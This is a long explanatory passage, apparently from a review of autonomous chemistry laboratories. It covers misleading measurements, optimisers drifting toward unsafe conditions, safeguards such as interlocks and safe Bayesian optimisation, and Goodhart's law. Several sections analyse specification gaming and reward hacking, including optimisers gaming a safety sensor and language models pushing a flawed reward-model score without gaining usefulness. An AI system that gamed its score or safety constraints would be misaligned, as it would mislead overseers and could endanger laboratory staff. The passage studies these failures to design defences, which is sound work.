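The chromatography campaign also shows how a common score can mislead. Chemists often track conversion, the share of starting material that a reaction has used up. Two of the oxidant systems used up nearly all of it, but their best wells gave less than a tenth as much product signal as the best permanganate well, because most of the material had turned into something else. Liu and colleagues point out that ranking by conversion alone would have selected poor conditions. They had told the agent to look for product, so it did not settle on those conditions.

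The agent dealt correctly with another problem, a by-product under the product peak. About 1.1% of carbon atoms are a heavier form, carbon-13. A molecule with 14 carbon atoms should therefore show a second signal in a mass spectrometer, one mass unit higher and about 15% as strong as the first. In the weakest wells, the ratio of the two signals did not fit 14 carbons, which showed that an impurity was leaving the column at the same time as the product. The agent reported those product readings as upper limits. The impurity mattered only in wells that had almost no product, so it could not have changed which well won.

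Three chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the product, and a purified sample of the dye later confirmed it. A separate analysis of the same chromatograms in the manufacturer's software gave the same ranking. That analysis could have caught a processing error but not a fault in the samples.

An agent can also test a suspicious reading by running another experiment. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) connected agents to a robot that pipettes coloured dyes. In one experiment, wells filled by the eighth of eight pipette channels gave readings 28% to 47% lower than the rest, which made that channel look faulty. The robot had stirred the dye beforehand with only the other seven channels, because all eight would not fit in the trough. The agent repeated the procedure with the first channel left out of the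 stirring instead, and the low reading moved to that channel.

Only the eighth channel had been accurate. Stirring had coated the inside of the other seven tips with dye, which increased the amount they delivered by about 41%. In an earlier experiment, an agent had blamed a faulty dilution on inadequate mixing, and a person had to watch the video to see that some tips were pressed against the bottom of the wells.

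Delley and colleagues also tested agents against a withheld reference on live equipment, which OPERA did not do. An agent had to use an ordinary camera to work out which dyes were in four unknown mixtures and how much of each. The researchers scored its answers against the true composition, measured with a separate plate reader, and never showed it the scores.

In one run, the agent's answers got worse as it did more experiments, and its error score (zero is perfect) rose from 247 to 307 over four rounds. It had added concentrated dye to the unknown mixtures to tell them apart, but the dye overloaded the camera's red channel, and the robot could not accurately dispense the small volumes involved. This was poor experimental design rather than gaming, because the agent had no score to optimize.

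The agent later identified both problems from the mismatch between its model and its data, and wrote them down for the next run. With those notes, a second agent reached an error of 58 on a new set of mixtures. The improvement is encouraging but comes from one pair of runs. In another pair, where each agent had to plan all its measurements in advance, the error rose from 142 to 162 despite the notes.

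## What happens when the highest-scoring conditions are unsafe?

Even when its score is accurate, an automated search can choose unsafe conditions. Most reactions run faster when they are hotter or more concentrated, and many gas reactions run faster at higher pressure. A search scored only on yield or speed therefore tends to raise these settings, and its score includes no penalty for raising them past the point where a chemist would stop.

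### Why the search ends at the limit

As a rough rule, chemists expect a reaction to go twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical reaction that gives off heat, has no side reactions and runs for ten minutes.

| Temperature | Yield | Heat released per minute at the start (60 °C = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 39% | 1 |
| 70 °C | 63% | 2 |
| 80 °C | 86% | 4 |
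| 90 °C | 98% | 8 |
| 100 °C | over 99.9% | 16 |

If the permitted range ends at 100 °C, the search ends there too. The last 10 °C adds about 2 points of yield and doubles the rate at which the reaction releases heat. Cooling does not keep pace, because the heat a cooling jacket removes grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the jacket. Above some temperature, the reaction releases heat faster than the equipment can remove it, and the mixture keeps heating itself. Chemists call this thermal runaway, and measuring the yield does not show how close the reaction is to it.

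Excess heat lowers the score in some reactions, as it did in the bromination at Merck when the product began to decompose. But the equipment may be in danger well below the temperature at which the product decomposes.

Bayesian optimisers may also try conditions at the limits of the range before they have any evidence of a high yield there. A Gaussian process is usually least certain at the edges, where it has data on only one side, and the upper confidence bound increases with uncertainty.

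*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, names toxic emissions, fires and explosions as the main risks in chemistry and materials science, and notes that the small quantities in these laboratories limit the scale of most incidents. Small quantities do not offer the same protection in biology, where an escaped organism can multiply. The protection is also lost when a reaction moves to a larger reactor. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the surface through which to lose heat. A recipe that was harmless in narrow tubing can therefore overheat uncontrollably in a tank, and its score from the original campaign does not reflect that danger.

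### Gaming or an honest trade-off?

An unsafe optimum counts as specification gaming if the experimenters would have rejected the recipe beforehand. Suppose a team sets an upper limit of 150 °C because that is the highest temperature its heater can reach. Everyone on the team knows that the solvent would burst the vial well below that temperature, but nobody enters this into the software. If the optimiser proposes 145 °C, the proposal counts as gaming because it meets the written limit but exceeds the lower one that everyone assumed.

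Another team might know that the hotter recipe is riskier, put the reactor behind a shield and accept the risk for a higher yield. An outsider may think this is a bad trade-off, but the search has done what the team wanted.

A penalty in the score turns a limit into a trade-off, sometimes by accident. If the score is the yield minus 5 points for every bar of pressure above the limit, a recipe with an 80% yield that exceeds the limit by 2 bar scores 70 and beats a recipe with a 68% yield that stays within it. The search will favor exceeding the limit whenever the extra yield outweighs the penalty. That may be acceptable if the risk is wear on a pump, but if a vessel could burst, the limit has to be a hard constraint, as Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend for known damage thresholds.

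### The accident record

A brief literature search, which did not cover incident reports, found no accident or near miss in an automated laboratory that anyone has traced to an optimiser's choice of conditions. The closest examples are in *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety controls in autonomous laboratories. Its list includes reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended, robot collisions, and mix-ups of materials that brought incompatible reagents together. The paper gives no laboratory, date or source for any of them, so the overheated reactions cannot count as documented cases.

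*Safe-SDL* also describes, secondhand, a synthesis in which an AI-directed system made a by-product with exactly the same mass as the target compound. The mass spectrometer could not tell the two apart, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but this kind of error could become a safety problem because software that misidentifies what is in a flask may add something unsafe to it.

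Damage caused by an optimiser is plausible but undocumented, and the lack of named cases is only weak evidence of safety. *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* points out that no authoritative database records accidents and near misses even in ordinary laboratories. It cites a count of more than 260 accidents in American chemical laboratories since 2001. Most of them involved casualties, which suggests that milder events rarely enter the statistics.

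### Fixed limits and interlocks

The simplest safeguard is to keep dangerous settings out of the search. This works when people know the danger and can express it in terms of the settings, but limiting each setting separately is often not enough. High temperature and high concentration may each be safe when the other is low, but dangerous together. Eight settings have 256 combinations of minimum and maximum values, and nobody is likely to have considered all of them. Limits can also apply to combinations, such as a lower maximum temperature for concentrated mixtures, but they only exclude the dangerous combinations that somebody has thought of.

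Conditions in a reactor can exceed a safe limit even when the software's settings stay within it. If the software sets the heater to 80 °C and the reaction gives off heat, the mixture may reach 110 °C. A hardware interlock responds to the measured state instead of the setting. It might cut the heater and stop the pumps when a separate thermometer passes a fixed value, regardless of the software's commands. Passive devices such as relief valves and rupture disks, which open under excess pressure, need no thermometer or power supply. *Safe-SDL* recommends these as protection that still works when the whole control system has failed. For very fast processes, it advises limiting the available energy. Flash Joule heating, for example, takes a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for a person to react.

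Even with an interlock, the optimiser may return to unsafe conditions. If the interlock trips near the end of a run, most of the product may already have formed, and the run may score well. The optimiser would then try the same conditions again, and an interlock meant for emergencies would be used as a routine control. This is plausible but undocumented. The software should record any trip as a failed run, whatever the yield, which would easily prevent the problem.

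Some checks happen before a run, and others monitor the laboratory around it. In the dye experiments of Delley and colleagues, every block of commands first had to pass a simulation on a digital twin of the robot. The simulation rejected a plan to lower eight pipette tips, which span 72.0 mm, into a trough 71.2 mm long. The digital twin tracks volumes, positions and time, so the experiments fairly tested whether it could catch collisions and empty wells. It also applies rules about incompatible chemicals, but experiments with dye and water could hardly test those. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes cameras that watch a laboratory for fires, missing protective equipment and injured workers. Such a system can speed up the response to an accident, but it does not restrict what the optimiser tries.

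### Learning from failed runs

Fixed limits cannot cover a danger that nobody knows about before the campaign. The optimiser can instead learn from failed runs which conditions are unworkable. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. It considers failures that give no measurement, such as a synthesis that produces nothing to test, so the optimiser learns only that the run failed, not how close it came to working.

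Their method fits two models. One is the usual Gaussian process, which predicts the objective from the successful runs. The other is a classifier, trained on successes and failures, which estimates the probability that an untested condition will work. The software can combine them in three ways:

- It can multiply the acquisition score by the probability of success.
- It can discard every candidate whose probability is below a threshold and rank the rest by acquisition score.
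- It can average the two numbers and give the probability more weight as failures accumulate. In one version, if 30% of the runs so far have failed, the probability counts for 30% of the total.

In an invented example, candidate A has an acquisition score of 0.9 and a 30% chance of working, and candidate B has a score of 0.6 and an 80% chance. Multiplying score by probability gives 0.27 for A and 0.48 for B, so B is chosen. A threshold of 50% also selects B, but a threshold of 20% admits both, and A is chosen for its higher score. In the first and third methods, Hickman and colleagues usually counted any probability above 50% as 50%, so that the search would not get stuck in regions already known to work. With that cap, B is still chosen, but only by 0.30 to 0.27.

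They tested the strategies on mathematical functions with forbidden regions and on existing chemical data, not in a running laboratory. The table shows results for two of the functions, with 100 repeats of 100 trials each, and for a set of 270 possible cancer drugs. In the drug set, a "failure" is a molecule that chemists cannot make. Chemists had attempted only 96 of the 270, and a model supplied the results for the rest.

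| Strategy | Failed trials, Branin function | Failed trials, Dejong function | Failed trials, drugs | Share of drugs tried before finding the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore failures | 83.1% | 93.3% | 32.8% | 7.6% |
| Record a failure as the worst result so far | 3.2% | 8.3% | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Require a 20% chance of success | 24.5% | 83.6% | 28.7% | 8.3% |
| Require a 50% chance | 9.4% | 49.6% | 27.8% | 10.9% |
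| Require an 80% chance | 7.9% | 16.0% | 19.9% | 16.2% |

The first row shows the risk of deleting failed runs from a laboratory's data. On the two functions, the optimiser got stuck in a forbidden region and kept proposing the same conditions because the failures had no effect on its model. Recording each failure as the worst result so far avoided most violations, but it also made the search less likely to explore nearby conditions. That strategy did poorly when the best conditions lay close to the forbidden region, as they are likely to for a reaction that improves with heat.

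Caution had a drawback in the drug data too. The 80% threshold gave the fewest failures but needed about twice as many trials as the 20% threshold to find the best molecule. In a third test, on 1,276 possible solar-cell materials of which only 111 were stable, learning from failures led to both fewer failures and a faster search. With a 50% threshold, the search tried about 52 materials on average before finding a suitable one, compared with about 114 without learning from failures.

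Hickman and colleagues assume failures are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic". For very serious failures, such as those that damage an instrument or produce a dangerous substance, they suggest a threshold near 80%. That is sensible for a blocked tube but doesn't protect against an explosion, since the rule would still admit a run with a predicted 20% chance of one. Even a 1% risk per run gives a roughly 40% chance of at least one accident in 50 runs.

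Even with a better threshold, the classifier has no examples of failure to learn from until something has failed, so the first failure may be the accident it was meant to prevent. The method also works only if somebody can recognise the failures. A run that slowly corrodes a seal or leaks a toxic gas may still return a good yield, and the software will record it as a success.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

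If a sensor can measure how close each run comes to danger, the optimiser can learn about the boundary without crossing it. Safe Bayesian optimisation fits a model to that safety reading and tries a condition only if

μ − β × σ ≥ h

where μ is the predicted safety reading, σ is its uncertainty, β sets the degree of caution and h is the lowest acceptable value. The left-hand side is the lower confidence bound. The formula that ranks candidates by yield adds uncertainty to the prediction. Here the software subtracts it, so a condition that looks attractive because nobody has tried it stays off limits for the same reason.

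Suppose the safety reading is the margin between a run's peak pressure and the vessel's pressure limit. The team requires a margin of at least 2 bar, sets β to 2 and starts from a condition at 60 °C that it knows is safe. All the numbers are invented.

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Predicted margin | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 °C | 62% | 6 bar | 0.5 bar | 5 bar | Yes |
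| 75 °C | 70% | 5 bar | 1 bar | 3 bar | Yes |
| 85 °C | 78% | 4 bar | 1.5 bar | 1 bar | No |

An ordinary optimiser would test 85 °C immediately, while the safe one tests 75 °C first. If the measured margin there is 5.1 bar, the model's uncertainty about nearby temperatures falls. The prediction for 85 °C might change to 4.1 bar with an uncertainty of 0.9, which gives a lower bound of 2.3 and allows the optimiser to test that temperature. If the margin at 75 °C were only 3.5 bar, the prediction for 85 °C would fall and the optimiser would still not be allowed to test it.

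*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method of this kind, SafeOpt, which dates from 2015. SafeOpt extends the safe region using a known limit on how fast the safety reading can change. For example, if the margin cannot shrink by more than 0.2 bar per degree, a lower bound of 3 bar at 75 °C guarantees at least 2 bar up to 80 °C. Within the safe region, SafeOpt identifies conditions that might still be the best and conditions that might enlarge the region if measured. It then runs the one with the most uncertain prediction, so it uses some of its experiments to map the boundary.

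The original SafeOpt applied its safety threshold to the objective itself. This suits a robot that is dangerous when it performs poorly, but not a reaction whose yield rises as its safety margin shrinks. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes the version a chemist would need, with one model for the objective and another for each safety reading. Fiedler and colleagues cite uses that include robot control, brain stimulation and particle accelerator tuning, but none in chemistry.

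A method can be called "safe" without using the cautious rule. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) proposes using the upper confidence bound on safety, μ + β × σ, and allows some violations to make the search faster. In the example above, the upper bound at 85 °C is 7 bar, so such a method would allow that run immediately.

### What a safe search has to assume

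SafeOpt must start from conditions already known to be safe and can only search outwards from them, so it will never reach a better region that lies beyond a band of unsafe conditions. That limitation is reasonable when the reaction is dangerous.

The method also assumes that danger grows gradually, which is not true of thermal runaway. The pressure margin may shrink slowly over 30 °C and then collapse within 5 °C, and a model fitted to the slow stretch will predict that the slow decline continues. A correct limit on the rate of change would prevent this mistake, but it would have to account for the steepest part of the curve. Fiedler and colleagues note that estimating this limit by experiment itself requires safe experiments.

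SafeOpt's safety also depends on the choice of β. The theory behind SafeOpt gives a formula for β, but the result is often so cautious that the search can hardly try new conditions, so programmers have generally used a fixed value of 2, 3 or 4 instead. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function with β fixed at 2, and 2,862 of the runs tried at least one unsafe condition. The test was demanding, because the threshold was only just below the function's average and much of the range was unsafe. But the noise was well behaved and the model had the right form, and a laboratory can't count on either. A margin of two standard deviations may be adequate at any one condition, but the search is safe only if the margin holds at every condition and every step.

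Newer formulas for β are less cautious and still carry a guarantee, provided the user supplies an upper limit on the unknown function's overall variation, a technical measure with no simple physical meaning. The follow-up paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that methods that depend on this limit cannot at present ensure safety in practice. Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant that relies instead on the limit on the function's rate of change, which an engineer can at least reason about in physical units such as bar per degree.

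A safety constraint also depends on its sensor and, as with yields, the model cannot correct for a gauge that consistently reads too low. Suppose a pressure gauge takes a reading every ten seconds and misses a spike that lasts one second. Faster reactions tend to produce sharper spikes, so the gauge would understate the pressure most under the most dangerous conditions. Those conditions would look safe and have the highest yields, so the search would settle among them. The optimiser would then be gaming the safety constraint instead of the objective. This failure is also plausible but undocumented. Safety readings therefore need an independent check at least as much as yields do.

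### Safe-SDL and other proposals

*Safe-SDL* combines several of these ideas in one design, intended mainly for laboratories where a language model writes the commands. It starts with a formal list of operating limits, covering temperatures, pressures, incompatible chemicals and where a robot may move. Software outside the language model checks every plan against this list.

A second component, called a control barrier function, corrects commands while the equipment is running. In its simplest form, it allows the temperature to rise no faster than

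γ × (limit − current temperature)

With a limit of 100 °C and γ set to 0.1 per minute, a reactor at 80 °C may warm by up to 2 °C per minute, and one at 95 °C by up to 0.5 °C per minute. If the AI requests faster heating, the controller substitutes the closest command that satisfies the rule. This provably keeps the temperature below the limit if the model of the reactor is accurate and the cooling is strong enough. If a reaction heats itself faster than the cooling can respond, no command satisfies the rule.

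The third component is a procedure for each operation. The software records the request, locks the equipment it needs, simulates the operation on a digital twin and checks the predicted states against the limits. It acts only if the check passes, and then confirms the result. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a plan to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the plan, and the AI proposes adding the catalyst slowly. The paper presents this as a documented intervention but gives no date or measured data, so it is better read as an illustration.

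*Safe-SDL* reports no experiments of its own, and its version note leaves results from real deployments to later editions. It cites benchmarks in which language models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards. These are a good argument for checks outside the model, but they don't show how well these particular checks would work. The paper's claim that no single failure could get through its several layers is too strong, because the simulation, the operating limits and the barrier function could all depend on the same faulty thermometer. The claim would require at least agreement between independent sensors, which the paper recommends elsewhere before any critical step.

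*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), the preprint of a perspective article in *Nature Reviews Chemistry*, compares the development of these laboratories with that of driverless cars and other autonomous machines. It argues that safety has to become central to the field as the laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry. Like *Safe-SDL*, it makes the case for safeguards without testing them.

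## Why can a longer search give a worse result?

A longer search can give a worse result because real readings contain errors, and more experiments mean more chances to find a condition whose reading is far too high. If every reading were exact, extra experiments could never make the outcome worse, because each new run would either beat the best result so far or leave it in place. The harm depends mainly on whether the error is random or comes from the condition itself.

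### Selection under random error

Imagine a laboratory that tests conditions at random. The true yields average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error averages zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and neither depends on the other. The variance of the readings is then

10² + 5² = 125

which gives a standard deviation of about 11.2 points. True differences in yield account for 100 of the 125, so on average only 0.8 of a reading's distance from the mean is real:

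expected true yield = 40 + 0.8 × (reading − 40)

Statisticians call the 0.8 a shrinkage factor. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed values lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 1,000 readings is therefore about 76%, and the expected true yield of that run is about 69%. A chemist who repeats the run will probably see the yield drop by about 7 points, although the reaction has not changed.

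Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Each reading is as likely to be too low as too high, but the winning one is usually too high, because errors that raise a reading make it more likely to win. The effect is largest when the options are similar. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for a choice among three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If their true values are 3 apart, the average shortfall is 0.07, because the best option nearly always has the highest estimate.

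The usual remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average, by an amount that depends on how much of the spread among them is noise. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and another from the following year both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis to do this. Mudd (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports simulations in which a newer correction of this type worked well even when its assumptions about sampling and selection were wrong.

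A Gaussian process makes a similar correction automatically. In this example, given one isolated reading and the right noise variance, it predicts a value 20% of the way from the reading back to the mean. Wakabayashi and Otsuka show that if the user sets the noise variance to zero, the model passes exactly through every reading and treats small random differences as real.

Random error therefore biases the best reading upward, but in this example it does not make a longer search worse. The expected true yield of the condition with the best reading rises from 54% when 10 conditions are tested to 62% with 100 and 69% with 1,000.

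### Adding a rare artefact

Now suppose that 1% of the conditions, chosen at random, produce a measurement artefact that adds 40 points to the reading, and the rest of the model stays the same. The table gives averages over many imagined searches, rounded to the nearest point.

| Conditions tested | Best reading, random error only | Its true yield | Best reading, with artefacts | Its true yield | Chance that the winner has an artefact |
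|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 54% | 59% | 53% | 9% |
| 30 | 63% | 58% | 68% | 54% | 24% |
| 100 | 68% | 62% | 78% | 52% | 57% |
| 300 | 72% | 66% | 88% | 50% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 69% | 97% | 54% | over 99% |

When artefacts are present, the best reading climbs by almost 40 points from the shortest search to the longest, while the true yield stays around the low fifties. The true yield falls from 54% to 50% between 30 and 300 conditions, because a longer search nearly always finds an artefact and picks it, while a short one often misses the artefacts and picks a good condition.

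After about 300 conditions the true yield starts to recover, because the search has found several artefacts and tends to choose one whose true yield is also decent. But only about ten of 1,000 conditions have artefacts, so the search does no better than a search of ten conditions without artefacts. It would need about 10,000 conditions to reach the 62% yield that a search without artefacts reaches with 100.

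The usual checks do little to expose the problem. The shrinkage formula lowers a reading of 97% to an estimate of about 85%, which is still about 30 points too high. A repeat on the same instrument would give about 93%. That drop is smaller than the one from 76% to 69% in the honest search, so the false result would look more reproducible than the real one.

Testing the measurement in advance may not help either. Across all conditions, the correlation between reading and true yield is 0.89 without artefacts and 0.84 with them, a difference the chemists could easily miss in a small trial. If they checked 30 random conditions, there would be a 74% chance that none had an artefact. The clearest warning would be an impossible yield of more than 100%, which would be the best of 1,000 readings in about three searches out of ten.

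If the artefact added only 10 points, it would produce the top result in roughly one in ten searches of 1,000 conditions and lower the average true yield by less than a point.

### How an artefact captures Bayesian optimisation

Artefacts are seldom scattered at random across the possible conditions. A by-product that inflates the reading usually builds up gradually as the temperature rises or the reaction runs for longer, so the reading rises gradually too. A Bayesian optimiser uses earlier readings to choose its next conditions, and it is designed to find and follow this kind of rise.

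It does so by means of a kernel, a formula for how closely the results at two conditions should agree. In a common version, the agreement between two temperatures is

exp(−distance² / (2 × length scale²))

This example uses the yields and random error from the one above, with a length scale of 20 °C. Before any runs, the model predicts a yield of 40% at every temperature. The laboratory then runs a reaction at 90 °C. The true yield is 40%, but an artefact adds 40 points, so the measured yield is 80%. The model's prediction rises to 72% at 90 °C, 68% at 100 °C and 59% at 110 °C, although the laboratory has run no reactions at the two higher temperatures. The false reading makes nearby temperatures look promising, and if the artefact grows with temperature, the next runs will seem to confirm this.

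Repeating the measurement on the same instrument increases the model's confidence in the false result. After one reading of 80%, the model predicts 72% at that temperature, with an uncertainty of 4.5 points. After four such readings, it predicts 78%, with an uncertainty of 2.4 points.

Expected improvement depends on the best reading so far, so a falsely high reading can also lower the expected improvement of other conditions. Suppose the best reading is 60%, and an untested candidate has a predicted yield of 65% with an uncertainty of 5 points. Its expected improvement is 5.4 points. If an artefact elsewhere then produces a reading of 75%, the candidate's expected improvement drops to 0.04 points and the optimiser will probably never test it, even though its predicted yield and uncertainty have not changed.

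Methods for escaping an ordinary local optimum only partly protect against artefacts. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe one that sets the model's baseline at each step to a random value between the lowest and highest readings so far. A high baseline makes unexplored regions look better. The method helped researchers grow high-quality films of strontium titanate in 44 runs. In a campaign with an artefact, it would move some runs away from the artefact, but if no valid reading could match the false one, the artefact would still be the campaign's reported best result.

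Some forms of Bayesian optimisation include a term for systematic error. When a laboratory has both a cheap measurement and a better, more expensive one, the model can treat the better result as a scaled version of the cheap one plus a discrepancy that varies with the experimental conditions. The model can learn that discrepancy only if the laboratory makes some of the better measurements.

Most real campaigns are far shorter than 1,000 runs. Wakabayashi and Otsuka cite one on titanium nitride films that took 11 experiments and one on carbon nanotubes that took about 100. In a random search of 50 conditions, an artefact affecting 1% of them would have about a 40% chance of appearing at least once. A Bayesian search would probably find a smooth artefact more often, because it can follow the slope from conditions where the artefact is still small.

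### Goodhart's law and the size of rare errors

In 1975, Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later, better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong as a general statement. In the search with random error alone, the reading was the target, and choosing by it still found much better conditions.

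El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when the law holds. They write

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the difference between them. In a laboratory, ξ would include both random error and artefacts. They then keep only the options with the highest M and ask what happens to G as the selection gets stricter. They call the law weak when selecting harder stops helping, and strong when it does harm.

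The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a normal distribution, they become rare very fast. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) points out that fewer than 1% of values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are more than 5 standard deviations above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large errors become rare slowly. If the chance of an error exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to the cube of that size, just over half of the errors larger than 4 units are also larger than 5.

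If the error and the true value both have light tails, very large values of either are so unlikely that the top-scoring options usually have a moderate amount of each. If only the error has a heavy tail, an extremely high score most likely comes from one enormous error, and the true value can be ordinary. The table shows the main cases in which the error does not depend on the goal.

| Goal | Error | What stricter selection does to the goal |
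|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising, though M says less and less about differences among the top options. |
| Limited range | Exponential | It rises and then levels off. |
| Limited range | Power law (heavy tail) | It rises, then falls back to the average without any selection. |
| Power law | Power law | It depends on which of the two has the heavier tail. |

When errors are heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting only mildly, even with a very good measure. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, a user should keep roughly the top half of the options, and with 0.99, no fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply to every kind of error. In the search with random error alone, the correlation was only 0.89, and choosing the top 0.1% worked well.

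A laboratory's goal usually has a limited range; a yield, for example, cannot exceed 100%. Its errors are also limited, because a detector has a maximum reading, so they cannot follow a true power law indefinitely. In the numerical example, the artefact never exceeds 40 points, and the true yield eventually recovers, as the theory predicts for light tails, but this takes thousands of conditions. If a laboratory stops at 300 conditions, its errors are rare and very large, which is much closer to the heavy-tailed case.

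Similar results hold for training language models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies language models trained to raise the score from a reward model, which is learned from human feedback, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. It proves that if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can get an arbitrarily high score and be no more useful than the original. The reward models tested in the paper had errors consistent with light tails. That is moderately reassuring about training with those reward models, but it has no bearing on the errors of a laboratory instrument.

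### When the error depends on the result

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is often false in chemistry. A by-product forms from the same starting material as the product, or from the product itself, so the artefact tends to grow as the true yield falls. A related objection, from a review published with Thomas and Kwa's post, is that a measure is typically reliable in the familiar conditions for which people chose it but may be unrelated to the goal elsewhere. An optimiser runs this risk when it leaves the range in which chemists checked its score.

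Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. When goal and error are both normal, the gain in the goal for each extra point of the measure is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be large when the goal is low. With a = 100, b = 25 and c = 0, this gives the shrinkage factor of 0.8 from the first example. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that if the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising whatever the covariance. They call this case benign.

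The gain in the formula can be negative if the error varies more than the goal. With a = 100, b = 400 and c = −150, the gain is −0.25, so real yield falls by 2.5 points for every 10-point rise in measured yield. A longer search can therefore do harm even without a heavy tail. The same thing happens in the earlier example of a by-product that absorbs three times as strongly as the product, because each point of product converted to by-product raises the reading by 2 points.

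Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. Stricter selection then pushes the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent cases would suggest. The effect of stricter selection therefore depends on where large errors occur as well as how often.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a feedback loop in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever it shows. The measure underestimated how easily the tastes shift, but was otherwise correct. Over 100,000 settings of the algorithm, its correlation with the goal was 0.8, but the setting with the highest measured score achieved less than 2% of the best possible value of the goal. A digital twin with one wrong parameter could plausibly mislead a laboratory in the same way, by ranking most recipes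 reasonably well but putting a very poor one at the top.

It is hard to predict the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate this point in advance for general-purpose AI, and that developers should therefore limit how far they optimise such systems. In a laboratory, the measured yield alone does not reveal this point either. But a chemist can isolate the product and weigh it, whereas no comparably simple test shows whether a general-purpose system serves its developers' intentions.

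### Why true reward can fall in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which action to take in each situation by trying to collect as much reward as possible. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that the true reward can rise at first and then fall as the program gets better at collecting a flawed reward. The paper's explanation doesn't depend on random error or heavy tails.

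A strategy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The achievable strategies form a flat-sided solid, like a cut gemstone but with many dimensions, and the reward increases in a fixed direction through it. The flawed reward and the true reward each have their own direction.

In the interior of the solid, moving in the direction of the flawed reward also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90°. Eventually the path hits a wall and has to follow it in whatever direction still raises the flawed reward. The true reward may fall along this part of the path.

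In an invented case, two quantities, x and y, start at zero. The flawed reward is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y. The limits are 1 for x and 2 for y.

| Position | x | y | Flawed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path reaches the limit on x | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| End of the search | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Until x reaches its limit, its benefit outweighs the harm from y. After that, only y can raise the flawed reward, and every further step lowers the true reward. This drop is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller, and more likely when the path is longer, because a longer path reaches more limits like the one on x.

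Karwowski and colleagues tested how often a longer search gives a worse result in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They chose pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to make flawed rewards of varying quality. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of the experiments. They also derived a geometric rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the true and flawed rewards.

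The 19.3% is not an estimate of the rate in laboratories, because the flawed rewards were random blends, whereas a laboratory's errors come from particular instruments and reactions. The program also knew its world and the flawed reward completely, so it could calculate a nearly perfect strategy for that reward. A campaign of 50 noisy runs seldom gets so close to the optimum of its own score, which gives some protection against optimizing that score too far.

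Karwowski and colleagues also assume that the program improves its strategy roughly by steepest ascent, whereas a Bayesian optimiser may jump across the range to an untested condition. Yields do not rise linearly with temperature or concentration, so reactor settings do not behave like the frequencies in their model. They found that short-sighted programs had smaller falls, which may be relevant because each run in most campaigns is a fresh reaction rather than a step in a long plan.

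The effect of limits does plausibly carry over. Suppose heat improves a reaction, while acid slowly destroys the product but inflates the measured yield. At first the optimiser raises the temperature and the real yield improves. Once the heater reaches its maximum, only more acid can raise the measured yield, and the real yield begins to fall. No laboratory has documented this sequence, but it needs only two settings and could happen within a few dozen runs.

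The full result applies more directly to reinforcement learning inside the laboratory, which King considers valuable for lower-level control rather than for choosing experiments. A program learning to control a pump or a heater can easily practise thousands of times in a digital twin, which is enough to optimise a flawed reward well past the point where it stops being useful.

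## How do laboratory cases compare with the classic examples of specification gaming?

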